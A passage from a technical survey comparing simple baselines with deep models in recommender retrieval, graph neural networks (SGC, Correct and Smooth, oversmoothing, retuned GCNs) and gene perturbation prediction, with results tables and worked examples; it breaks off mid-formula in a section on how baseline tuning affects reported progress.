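| Amazon Books | 674,044 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.063 |

The scores are lower than in the 2017 test because the model has to find the right item in the whole catalogue instead of among 101 candidates. The mixture improves Hits@10 by 4% to 8% on films and by 35% to 40% on books. Some of the improvement may come from the vector the mixture learns for each user, rather than from the formula. SASRec and HSTU don't have such vectors, and the study doesn't measure their effect separately.

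The mixture is also practical to serve because it is made of dot products. A fast search can find a few thousand candidates, and the system then calculates the full score only for those. One version searches by the plain average of all the dot products, which equals a single dot product between averaged vectors. On Amazon Books, scoring every item took 128 milliseconds for a batch of 32 users. Searching by the average for 4,000 candidates took 2 milliseconds and kept about 95% of the top-100 hits.

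At LinkedIn, Borisyuk, Song and colleagues (2024) built in multiplication another way. In *LiNR*, they pass the user's and item's vectors through separate MLPs, multiply the outputs position by position, and pass the result through another MLP. They report that with proper tuning this can "reliably outperform dot product". This fits the synthetic test, since the network no longer has to learn multiplication from data. But Ding and Zhai note that MLPs of this type often fail to beat dot products elsewhere.

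Borisyuk and colleagues also found that a mixture of logits significantly improved on the dot product in LinkedIn's feed. Their system can scan every item on a graphics processor (GPU) in as little as 4 milliseconds, so the shortcut for dot products matters less than it did in 2020. The whole system raised daily use by professionals by 3%, but that gain reflects changes to filtering and updating as well as to the formula.

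The amount of computation required still affects where companies use learned formulas. Large systems often narrow the candidates in stages, and can use a slower formula once few are left. *A Learnable Fully Interacted Two-Tower Model for Pre-Ranking System* (2025) puts a small learned scorer at an intermediate stage, and describes a multi-layer MLP as too computationally demanding even there. *Hybrid GPU-CPU Retrieval for Personalized Search at Ultra-Large Scale* (2026) describes a search system that runs vector search and then a learned scorer on GPUs, with a separate CPU search for an inventory of tens of billions of items.

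Another option is to replace nearest-neighbour search with a learned index, as *Rethinking ANN-based Retrieval* (2026) does. In a seven-day test on a video service, views of videos with fewer than 5,000 previous views rose by 279%.

Two-tower models remain important in large systems. *CS3* (2026) describes an advertising system with over 400 million daily users where they are still the largest source of candidates. Improvements to the two-tower model raised revenue by 8.4% in one part of the system. Most of the gain came from making the model's output more consistent with that of the later ranking stages.

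## Graph neural networks with their non-linear layers removed

On small citation graphs, a graph neural network loses almost no accuracy when researchers remove its non-linear functions, so most of its accuracy there seems to come from averaging over neighbours. On some larger graphs, the linear version is several points less accurate. Stacking dozens of layers makes the standard network much worse, mainly because it becomes hard to train, though a deep network that does train can also overfit. With careful tuning, ordinary graph networks have caught up with newer graph transformers. Several popular benchmarks are poorly suited to these comparisons because a model that ignores the graph does nearly as well on them.

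The task is to label nodes. Cora, the most familiar example, has 2,708 research papers on seven topics, joined by 5,429 citation links. The model receives a list of the words used in each paper and the topics of only 140 papers, and must predict the topics of the rest. In the path-based networks for link prediction, each layer adds a non-linear step and extends the network's reach by one link. Researchers have separated these two effects in node labelling.

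### A graph convolution on three papers

The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Each layer averages a node's numbers with its neighbours' numbers, multiplies the result by learned weights, and replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). If node i has dᵢ neighbours, the average is

xᵢ / (dᵢ + 1) + the sum over neighbours j of xⱼ / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1))

Suppose paper B cites papers A and C, which have no other links. Each paper has one number, which is positive for the vocabulary of genetics and negative for that of physics. A starts at 4, B at 0 and C at −2. In one round of averaging, A and C keep half of their own number, B keeps a third, and each paper adds 1/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.41 of each neighbour's number. B starts at 0, so it adds nothing to A or C. A becomes 4/2 = 2, C becomes −2/2 = −1, and B becomes 0.41 × 4 − 0.41 × 2 = 0.82.

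With a weight of 1, ReLU changes C's −1 to 0 and leaves the other values unchanged. A second round then gives 1.33, 1.09 and 0.33, which puts C on the genetics side. Without ReLU, the second round gives 1.33, 0.68 and −0.17, and C stays just on the physics side. A real GCN has many numbers per node, so a second unit with the opposite sign could preserve the negative value that this one discards.

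Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, suspected that GCNs benefit from the averaging but not from the ReLU. Without ReLU, the weight matrices of all the layers multiply into a single matrix, leaving several rounds of averaging, which need no training, followed by logistic regression. They called this model Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). It uses information from nodes as far away as a GCN with the same number of layers does, but it is a linear classifier.

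The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three rows come from *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020), which ran both models as baselines.

| Graph | Nodes | GCN | SGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 70.9 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| WikiCS | 11,701 | 78.6 | 72.9 |
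| Arxiv | 169,343 | 71.7 | 69.4 |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 75.6 | 68.8 |

In the first three rows, SGC and the GCN nearly tie, as we would expect if the GCN's extra expressiveness were simply unneeded. Wu and colleagues thought SGC won on Citeseer because it has fewer parameters and so overfits less. But they tuned SGC's weight penalty on each graph and ran the GCN from its published code, so tuning could also explain the one-point lead.

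The lower rows suggest that the non-linear layers do help on larger graphs, but it is hard to say by how much. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024) reports 77.6 for SGC on WikiCS and 78.6 for the GCN, a gap of one point instead of nearly six.

SGC is much faster to train than the GCN. On five text classification datasets, where the nodes are documents and words, it scored within 0.6 points of the GCN. Training took 19 seconds instead of 1,205 on one dataset and 3 seconds instead of 252 on another. On a Reddit graph with 233,000 nodes, the GCN ran out of memory, while SGC scored 94.9. That was higher than two GCN variants that sample neighbours to save memory (93.0 and 93.7), but lower than the best network (96.4).

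SGC did badly on tasks that label a whole graph, such as predicting the properties of a molecule. Its error on one quantum chemistry dataset was 0.03, against 0.01 for more advanced networks. GIN, a network designed to distinguish graphs that a GCN cannot, also scored much higher than SGC on two graph classification datasets. On Cora, however, GIN scored 77.6 and SGC 81.0. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) likewise finds that GIN variants do worse than classic networks on most graphs where neighbours share labels. GIN's extra expressiveness therefore helps on some tasks and seems to do harm on others.

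### Correct and Smooth

Huang and colleagues went further and removed the graph from training almost entirely. Their method, Correct and Smooth, starts with a linear model or a small MLP that labels each node from its own features. It then runs label propagation, an older technique that spreads known values along links, on the graph twice.

The first pass corrects the classifier's errors. Suppose an unlabelled paper has two neighbours in the training set, both on genetics, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 for genetics, which are too low by 0.4 and 0.2. One version of the method adds the average of these errors, 0.3, to the unlabelled paper's score for genetics, raising it from 0.4, say, to 0.7. For papers further from the training set, it averages the neighbours' estimated errors, and a tuned factor scales the corrections. The second pass resets the training papers'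 scores to their true labels, then smooths all the scores by moving each paper's closer to its neighbours'.

The table compares accuracy when the method uses only the training labels. The last column shows the best graph network Huang and colleagues could find for each dataset at the time.

| Graph | Propagation alone | MLP alone | GCN | Best Correct and Smooth | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
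| Arxiv | 68.5 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Products | 74.8 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| Cora | 86.5 | 74.1 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Citeseer | 70.6 | 68.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 78.0 |
| Pubmed | 83.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 90.3 |

Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed scores are higher here than in the SGC study because 60% of the nodes had training labels. Label propagation, which has no learned parameters and does not use product descriptions, nearly matches the GCN on Products. Adding the validation labels, which a GCN normally uses only for tuning, put Correct and Smooth ahead of the best graph network on seven of nine datasets.

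The most accurate version of the model also had 93% fewer parameters than the best graph network on Products, 85% fewer on Arxiv and 98% fewer on Cora. On Products, a version with a linear classifier still beat the best network while using 137 times fewer parameters and training in less than a hundredth of the time.

Simplicity doesn't explain all of this, because Correct and Smooth uses the neighbours' known labels when it makes a prediction and a GCN doesn't. When Huang and colleagues smoothed the classifier's scores without using labels, the MLP version fell from 84.2 to 80.3 on Products, still above the GCN's 75.6. But that MLP also received a spectral embedding, a set of numbers computed from the graph that describe where each node sits in it. A linear model with smoothing scored 78.7 with the embedding but only 66.3 without it, well below the GCN. So a simple model can match the GCN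 on Products, but it needs information from the graph in some other form.

### Why very deep graph networks fail

A standard GCN does best with two or three layers and gets steadily worse as more are added. The usual explanation is oversmoothing, in which repeated averaging over neighbours makes all the nodes' vectors alike. In the three-paper example, ten rounds of averaging without ReLU give 0.574 for A, 0.700 for B and 0.568 for C. The difference between A and C has almost vanished, and B stands out only because it has more links.

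The other explanation, which applies to any deep network, is that the correction signal used in training can shrink as it travels back from the output. Each layer multiplies the signal by that layer's weights. If every layer halves it, a layer 20 steps back receives about a millionth of the signal and hardly learns.

Peng, Lei and Wei (2024), in *Beyond Over-smoothing*, independently varied the number of averaging rounds and the number of extra weight matrices in SGC. With at most two extra matrices, accuracy on Cora held up until about 120 rounds, but with around eight it dropped sharply. In their formula the extra matrices have no non-linear functions between them, so they can't represent anything that one matrix couldn't. Expressiveness therefore can't explain the drop, and the remaining explanation is how the model trains.

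They also compared the accuracy of several proposed remedies on Cora at different depths.

| Layers | GCN | GCN with random link removal | GCN with batch normalisation | GCNII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 77.6 | 82.2 |
| 8 | 69.5 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 84.2 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 72.3 | 84.6 |
| 32 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 85.4 |
| 64 | 28.7 | 49.5 | 55.9 | 85.5 |

Removing links at random slows the smoothing, but the deep network still fails. GCNII mixes each node's original features back in at every layer and keeps the weight matrices close to the identity matrix. Peng and colleagues applied these changes separately to the averaging and to the trained layers, and found that most of the benefit came from the trained layers.

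In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by testing the parts of a 128-layer GCN separately. Averaging alone made the nodes alike only slowly. An ordinary MLP, which does no averaging, made them alike about as fast as the full GCN did, because its values all shrank towards zero. They point out that popular software encourages this shrinkage by giving GCNs starting weights that don't suit ReLU. Adding skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values, fixed the training problem and kept their GCNs stable at up to 1,024 layers. On many datasets, though, GCNs with few layers still gave the best results.

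Overfitting also plays a part. In *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks*, Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi (2021) switched off dropout and the weight penalty and measured accuracy on the training labels, a check that is missing for the neural tensor network. GCNs on Cora reached high training accuracy at every depth they tried, but the deeper ones took longer to get there and did worse on new nodes. *Revisiting Over-smoothing in Deep GCNs* (2020) also suggests that overfitting may be the main cause. These results are compatible with the others, because a deep GCN with default settings often fails to train, but one that trains for long enough can memorise a small set of labels.

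### Graphs where neighbours differ

Averaging helps most when linked nodes tend to share a label. The table, from *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily*, includes an MLP that uses only each node's own features.

| Graph | Links between same-label nodes | MLP | SGC | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 83% | 86.7 | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| Pubmed | 80% | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Flickr | 24% | 89.4 | 59.0 | 69.1 |
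| Squirrel | 21% | 34.0 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 5% | 62.1 | 42.9 | 36.2 |

On Flickr and Roman-Empire, both graph models do far worse than the MLP. The GCN's non-linear layers help on Flickr but not on Roman-Empire. In Roman-Empire, the nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, and the links join adjacent or grammatically related words. Squirrel shows that neighbours can be informative even when their labels differ.

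Researchers built special networks for heterophilous graphs, where connected nodes often belong to different classes, but the evidence for these networks was weak. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) found duplicate nodes in the standard datasets, and removing them strongly affected the results. On the paper's new graphs, including Roman-Empire, standard networks almost always beat the specialised ones.

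Adding a residual connection to the GCN fixes much of the problem. The connection multiplies the node's own vector by separate weights and adds the result to the average, so the node's own information isn't lost among its neighbours'. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, got 91.3% on Roman-Empire with residual connections and 74.8% without them. Even the lower figure is twice the GCN's score in the table, so the settings must matter a lot too.

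### Retuned networks against graph transformers

In a graph transformer, any node can use information directly from any other, even if no link joins them. By 2024, several transformers were well ahead of the classic networks in published results. Luo and colleagues retuned three classic networks: the GCN; GraphSAGE, which always keeps a node's own vector separate; and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They searched over one to ten layers, three widths, dropout, normalisation and residual connections. They retrained the transformers with the same search plus the transformers' own settings.

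The table gives accuracy, except for Questions and ogbn-proteins, where the measure is the area under the ROC curve.

| Graph | GCN, earlier result | GCN, retuned | Best retuned classic | Best retrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| WikiCS | 77.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Questions | 76.1 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
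| ogbn-proteins | 72.5 | 77.3 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| ogbn-products | 75.6 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| pokec | 75.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.1 |

A classic network came first on 17 of the 18 datasets, all except Roman-Empire. Many of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs, so the classic networks are better described as matching the transformers than beating them. When Luo and colleagues retrained Polynormer, the strongest transformer on most of these graphs, its scores changed by at most 1.1 points, while the GCN gained more than 10 points on two of the graphs. The earlier gap between transformers and classic networks therefore came largely from poorly tuned baselines.

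This result doesn't favour linear models, though. The retuned GCN beats SGC's 2019 scores by 4.1 points on Cora, 1.2 on Citeseer and 2.2 on Pubmed, so SGC originally tied with GCN partly because GCN was undertuned. Nobody ran the same search for SGC, which has fewer settings to tune. Dropout helped the classic networks everywhere, which suggests overfitting was a constant risk. Correct and Smooth has held up better, and its score of 84.2 on Products (the same dataset as ogbn-products) is still slightly above that of the best retuned network.

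### Fixed averages and weak benchmarks

Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, returned to the idea behind SGC with a stronger classifier. They compute fixed summaries of each node's neighbourhood, such as the mean or maximum, over several rounds. Unlike SGC, which keeps only the last round, they train a well-tuned MLP on the summaries from every round and the node's own features. The MLP matched or beat graph networks and transformers on 12 of 14 benchmarks. The exceptions were Roman-Empire and Minesweeper, where the best networks use 10 to 15 layers and depend on residual connections.

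On most of these benchmarks, then, a non-linear classifier helps, but non-linear layers between the rounds of averaging don't. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz add that graph networks often overfit before they learn a useful way to combine neighbours, so better training might improve them. Their result could mean that the task doesn't need learned averaging, or that current networks are bad at learning it.

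Other ways of turning a graph into a table also do well. *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* (2025) fed such a table to a pretrained model and scored 46.7 on Squirrel, against 45.0 for the retuned GCN. But the pretrained model is also a deep network, so this result does not show a shallow model beating a deep one. Bazhenov (2024), in *GraphLand*, tested models on 14 industrial datasets and found that boosted decision trees with added graph features sometimes performed very well.

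The benchmarks may hide real differences between models. Katsman (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, compared graph networks with a well-tuned MLP that used only node features, and found that the graph added little on five of seven popular datasets. Datasets where the graph barely improves predictions can't show whether a network needs non-linear layers to use it. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that graph learning will lose relevance unless it moves to benchmarks closer to real applications.

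The old datasets are still popular. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. On Cornell, one of the older graphs where neighbours differ, the best MLP result from any paper beat every other kind of model in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset. This comparison favours the MLP, because the other models are represented only by the results in each paper. Two-thirds of the papers also reported a significantly worse score for at least one baseline than another paper had already published. As of October 2026, networks that pass messages between neighbours, as the GCN does, led on 47% of the datasets and graph transformers on 39%, a split that had barely changed in two years.

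## Linear baselines against foundation models in predicting gene perturbations

Large pretrained models of cells have lost to simple baselines at predicting the effects of switching a gene on or off. In a 2025 comparison, none of seven deep models did better than adding two measured effects or predicting an average. Critics replied that the usual error measures favor predicting the average, and that deep models win on better measures. Later results support part of this reply. By December 2026, one very large model had clearly beaten the average across many tests, but the leading entries in a public contest still relied on measurements of the same genetic change in other cells.

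### Filling in a table of genes

Researchers can measure a gene's activity by counting the RNA copies made from it. In a perturbation experiment, they raise or lower the activity of one or two genes and measure how all the others respond. The results form a table with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes and so about 200 million possible pairs. That is far too many to test, so researchers want models to predict the missing columns.

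Recommender systems fill in a similar table, but they usually have a few ratings from each user. For a new perturbation, the entire column is missing, so the model needs other information about the perturbed gene.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on general data, in this case measurements of huge numbers of single cells. Two of them, scGPT and scFoundation, had been published with claims that they could predict the effects of perturbations. The other three (scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) were not designed for this, so the researchers added a linear step to convert their cell vectors into gene activity. They also tested GEARS, a graph network that uses known relations between genes, and CPA, which learns a vector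 for each perturbation.

### Adding two effects

The first test, on pairs of genes, used data from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in K562, a line of leukaemia cells, and measured the activity of 19,264 genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits. Their main error measure was the distance between the predicted and measured values for the 1,000 genes most active in untreated cells.

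One baseline predicts no change from untreated cells. The other, the additive baseline, adds the effects of the two single perturbations:

prediction = (value with A) + (value with B) − (value in untreated cells)

Suppose a gene has a value of 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 when A is switched on and 2.5 when B is switched on. The additive baseline adds the two effects, 1.0 and 0.5, to the untreated value and predicts 3.5 when both are on, while the no-change baseline predicts 2.0. The values are logarithms, so adding effects means multiplying the underlying changes. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the additive baseline predicts roughly a sixfold rise.

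Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline, even though all of them had trained on the same single-gene measurements. The result was the same for the genes that changed most and for Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and measured changes from untreated cells.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where the effect of perturbing two genes together differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the example, a measured value of 2.8 would be a buffering interaction, because the joint effect is weaker than the sum, and 4.5 would be a synergistic one. About 4% of the 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene were interactions. None of the seven deep models found them better than the no-change baseline did, although this is where a flexible model should have an advantage. The no-change baseline finds some buffering interactions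 because its predictions differ most from the sum where the single effects are large, and those are also the cases with the most effect to buffer, but it can never find synergy. The deep models rarely predicted synergy, and were even more rarely right when they did.

For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction for every perturbation. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but much less than the measurements did.

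### A bilinear model for unseen genes

The second test used genes that the models had never seen perturbed, in three datasets where researchers had lowered the activity of one gene at a time. The additive baseline has nothing to add here, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used two others. One predicts the average of all the training perturbations. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Y is the table of measurements. G holds a vector of ten numbers for each measured gene, and P holds another such vector for each perturbation. W is a learned matrix, and b holds each gene's average over the training perturbations.

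This is RESCAL's formula with a single relation, plus the averages, but it is much simpler to train. The gene vectors come from principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that best summarise the training table. Each perturbation reuses the vector of the gene it targets, so the model can handle new perturbations. With those vectors fixed, a formula gives the best W directly, so training doesn't depend on an optimiser that could fail.

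None of the deep models consistently beat the average or the linear model. This test left out CPA, which isn't designed for unseen genes, and scFoundation, which needs measurements of genes that were missing from most of the data.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put the deep models' vectors into the linear model, replacing G with gene vectors from scGPT or scFoundation, and P with vectors made from the gene annotations in GEARS. With these vectors, the linear model did as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own output layers, or better, so the non-linear output layers weren't getting anything extra out of the vectors. With the scGPT and scFoundation vectors, the linear model also beat the average, but it didn't consistently beat the version whose vectors came from the training data alone. Pretraining on millions of unperturbed cells therefore gave the models some useful information,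 but not much that a small table of perturbations couldn't also provide.

The only approach that consistently beat all the others was the same linear model with perturbation vectors computed from a different cell line, where researchers had already perturbed many of the same genes.

The deep models might have done better with more tuning and training. They ran mostly with default settings, and a three-day limit on fine-tuning gave scFoundation only five passes through the data. The linear model wasn't carefully tuned either, since Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fixed its vector length and penalty in advance. They asked the deep models' developers to check the code. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, independently found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

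Weak baselines had made the earlier claims look stronger. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested GEARS on unseen single genes. It compared GEARS with CPA, the no-change baseline and a linear model that spreads effects along an inferred gene network. That comparison left out the average. The linear baseline in the scGPT paper seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

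### Do the metrics reward the average?

One reason an uninformative average can score well is that most genes barely respond to any given perturbation, the problem that gives *Needles in the Haystack* its title. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 1 and the rest don't change at all. Predicting no change for every gene gives a total squared error of 20. A model that gets all 20 changes exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 980 genes has an error of 980 × 0.0225, or about 22, so it scores worse even though a biologist would much prefer it.

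The second is that many perturbations cause the same general response, such as slower growth and signs of stress. Suppose the average change in four genes is (−2, −2, 0, 0), and one perturbation changes them by (−2, −2, 1, 0). The average has a correlation of 0.96 with this perturbation, even though it misses the change in the third gene, the only effect specific to that perturbation. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) found in *Systema* that such averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. They proposed measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from untreated cells. In the example, the target becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and the average prediction becomes all zeros, which earns no credit.

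Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested the metrics themselves. A useful metric should score a prediction known to be good far above one known to be uninformative. Across 14 datasets, mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed this check, while ranking measures and error measures weighted towards the affected genes passed it. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

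This is a good reply to the claim that deep models learn nothing useful. It is weaker against the result for gene pairs, because the additive baseline uses real information about both genes and beat the deep models even on the genes that changed most. In the slides for *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025), Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze also point out that scoring only those genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model isn't penalized for predicting changes in genes that didn't respond. They add that it is unclear what a good baseline would be once the average is subtracted.

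The choice of test cases also matters. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measured how much of the predictable signal a simple baseline captures for each perturbation. Baselines nearly solved about 40% of cases, but the share of signal they captured ranged from almost none to almost all, even within one type of test. An overall average can therefore hide a deep model's advantage on difficult cases. Selective data can also favor simple baselines. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen predicted only whether each gene would change and in which direction. A majority vote for each gene was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy collapsed on the full data.

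### Random forests and a model with 500 billion tokens

A comparison from October 2026 supports neither side completely. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, tested eight methods on unseen genes in six datasets. The table gives results for seven of the methods, averaged over the 50, 100 and 200 genes that changed most. The last column is the share of those genes that the method also ranked at the top.

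| Method | Information about the perturbed gene | Squared error | Correlation | Top genes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Gene annotations | 0.127 | 0.548 | 7.2% |
| Random forest | scFoundation vectors | 0.118 | 0.519 | 7.1% |
| Training average | None | 0.124 | 0.489 | 6.7% |
| Bilinear model | Training data | 0.143 | 0.477 | 6.1% |
| Linear regression | scFoundation vectors | 0.123 | 0.460 | 6.4% |
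| GEARS | Gene annotations | 0.165 | 0.452 | 6.3% |
| LPM | Learned vectors | 0.251 | 0.267 | 4.4% |

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it is non-linear but has no layers. Given the same scFoundation vectors, it beat linear regression on all three measures, which suggests the data contain useful non-linear patterns. But GEARS, a neural network, did much worse than a forest that also used gene annotations. The bilinear model from the 2025 comparison did worse than the plain average. All methods ran with default settings, so tuning could change the order. Even the best method found only about 7% of the most affected genes.

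LPM, the large perturbation model from *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, probably came last because it learns a separate vector for each perturbation, so a gene that was never perturbed in the training data has no trained vector.

Panagopoulos and colleagues also found an evaluation fault similar to the tied scores in link prediction. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, which the evaluation code copies to match the number of measured cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large. Even the average untreated cell, which should show no effect, appeared to have significant changes in 69% of cases. On one common metric, increasing the number of genes scored from 50 to the maximum changed the winner in 87% of comparisons.

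Other 2026 results also depend on the metric. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) reports one test in which a linear model using a language model's gene vectors had a Pearson delta of 0.515, against 0.460 for the best deep model. *STRAND* (2026) scored how well predictions for different perturbations could be told apart. On that metric, a linear baseline stayed at the chance score of 5.0, while the deep model reached at least 7.1.

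*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for a deep model. CellGemma is a language model trained on 564 million cell profiles, or 500 billion tokens, and fine-tuned on 15,905 genetic, drug and other perturbations. Across 32 tests, it recovered 49% of the signal that any model could recover given the noise, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model that covers a similar range of perturbations. On unseen genes in four cell lines, its correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, compared with 0.34 to 0.56 for the average response.

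CellGemma predicts only how a response differs from the average and leaves the shared part to the baseline, which may be one reason it succeeds where earlier models failed. The eight methods it was compared with don't include the additive baseline or the bilinear model. On pairs where both genes had been seen, CellGemma's correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.53 for the average, but the additive baseline would have been harder to beat.

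### Two public contests

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run two contests on unseen data. In the first, teams predicted the effects of reducing the expression of single genes in human embryonic stem cells. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models didn't consistently beat naive baselines. Almost all did worse on absolute error than a baseline that predicts the average, and because the rules didn't penalise this, the top teams concentrated on the other two metrics. Teams found that they could raise their score on one of these simply by making their predictions larger, and did so.

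Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a regression model from 1970 came 15th in a contest that more than 1,200 teams entered. The winning team combined a pretrained network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene changed in the training data, but the prize for the best performance over seven metrics went to a deep generative model pretrained on about 7 million cells.

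The second contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in cell lines for which they received data only on untreated cells, and were scored on six metrics. Teams could use any outside data. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), 298 of the 300 target genes already had published measurements in two other cell lines.

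The top five teams all started from such measurements and adjusted them for the new cells. Illumina, a DNA sequencing company, won with a score of 0.440. Its statistical method gave more weight to more reliable experiments. The company credits the win to its own large collection of perturbation data (Illumina, 2026). Two independent researchers came second with 0.335, using 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model. The third team, at 0.326, used a foundation model trained on over 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with existing measurements and applied a statistical correction.

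The models had learned what cells have in common but still not enough about how they differ. When the same gene was targeted in different cell lines, the responses predicted by the ten leading models had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, while the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55. Illumina's model also predicted too many significantly changed genes, typically about 500 per perturbation when the real number was usually between 22 and 44.

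### Data, noise and the form of the model

A shortage of perturbations explains much of this. A dataset may contain 100,000 cells, but the models in the first test of the 2025 comparison had only 162 different perturbations to learn from. Measurements from other cell lines helped the linear model far more than pretraining on unperturbed cells did, and also helped the contest winners. More data may also favour deep models. *PerturbDiff* (2026) introduced a network that led on nearly all metrics on two large datasets but came second on a smaller one.

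*The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that GEARS had a correlation of only 0.076 with measured responses, and that a simple linear baseline beat it and two other neural models. Using GEARS's predictions only to pick out similar training perturbations, then averaging the measured responses to those, raised the correlation to 0.211. Using the true answer to choose the neighbours gave 0.592. No real method can do that, but it shows that averaging known responses could work well if a model could identify which ones to average.

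Noise limits every model, and replicates of the same experiment often agree only modestly when the effect is weak. Noise does more harm to flexible models, which can fit it. The top three teams in the 2025 contest all avoided some of the noise by working with averages over many cells.

It is less clear whether the form of the model matters. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, built a linear model that gives each perturbation a short code shared by all cell lines, and each cell line a matrix that turns codes into changes in gene expression. It predicted responses in new cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. A smaller version with 930 parameters can adapt to a new line from ten measured perturbations. This shows that linear models can perform well, but the random forest results suggest that they miss something.

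Overfitting doesn't fit the 2025 results well, because a model that has memorised noise should make erratic predictions, and several of these models' predictions hardly varied. Near-constant predictions make sense for unseen genes, because a model trained on squared error minimises its expected error by predicting the average when it has no information about how a new gene differs from the others. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes a training method that penalises this collapse to the average. Missing information is a poor explanation for the gene pairs, though, because the models had been trained on both single effects and only needed to add them. Training difficulty seems a more likely cause of that failure. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues report only test errors, but the models' predictions for the single genes in the training set would help test this explanation. If those predictions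 were also nearly constant, the models never learned the effects they were supposed to combine.

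## How the strength of the baseline changes reported progress

The progress a paper reports depends heavily on its choice of baseline. Researchers have audited papers on web search, recommendation and equation solving, and found that weak baselines had inflated many of the claimed gains. In a broader test from October 2026, a language model wrote quick baselines for 36 published prediction tasks, and these matched or beat the new deep model on a third of the tasks. Such audits can show that the evidence for a new model is weak, but most can't show that the simpler model is better, because the researchers don't tune both models equally.

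### How unequal search creates a gap

If a new model scores 0.80 and its baseline scores 0.65, the paper can report a gain of 0.15. If tuning then raises the baseline to 0.785, the gain falls to 0.015, although the new model hasn't changed. Baselines can improve by more than that 0.135, as DistMult did on FB15k.

Unequal search can even create a gap between two identical models. Suppose a model's score depends on its settings, and random settings give scores spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.36. One try then averages 0.330, and the best of n tries averages

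0.30 + 0.06 × n / (n + 1)

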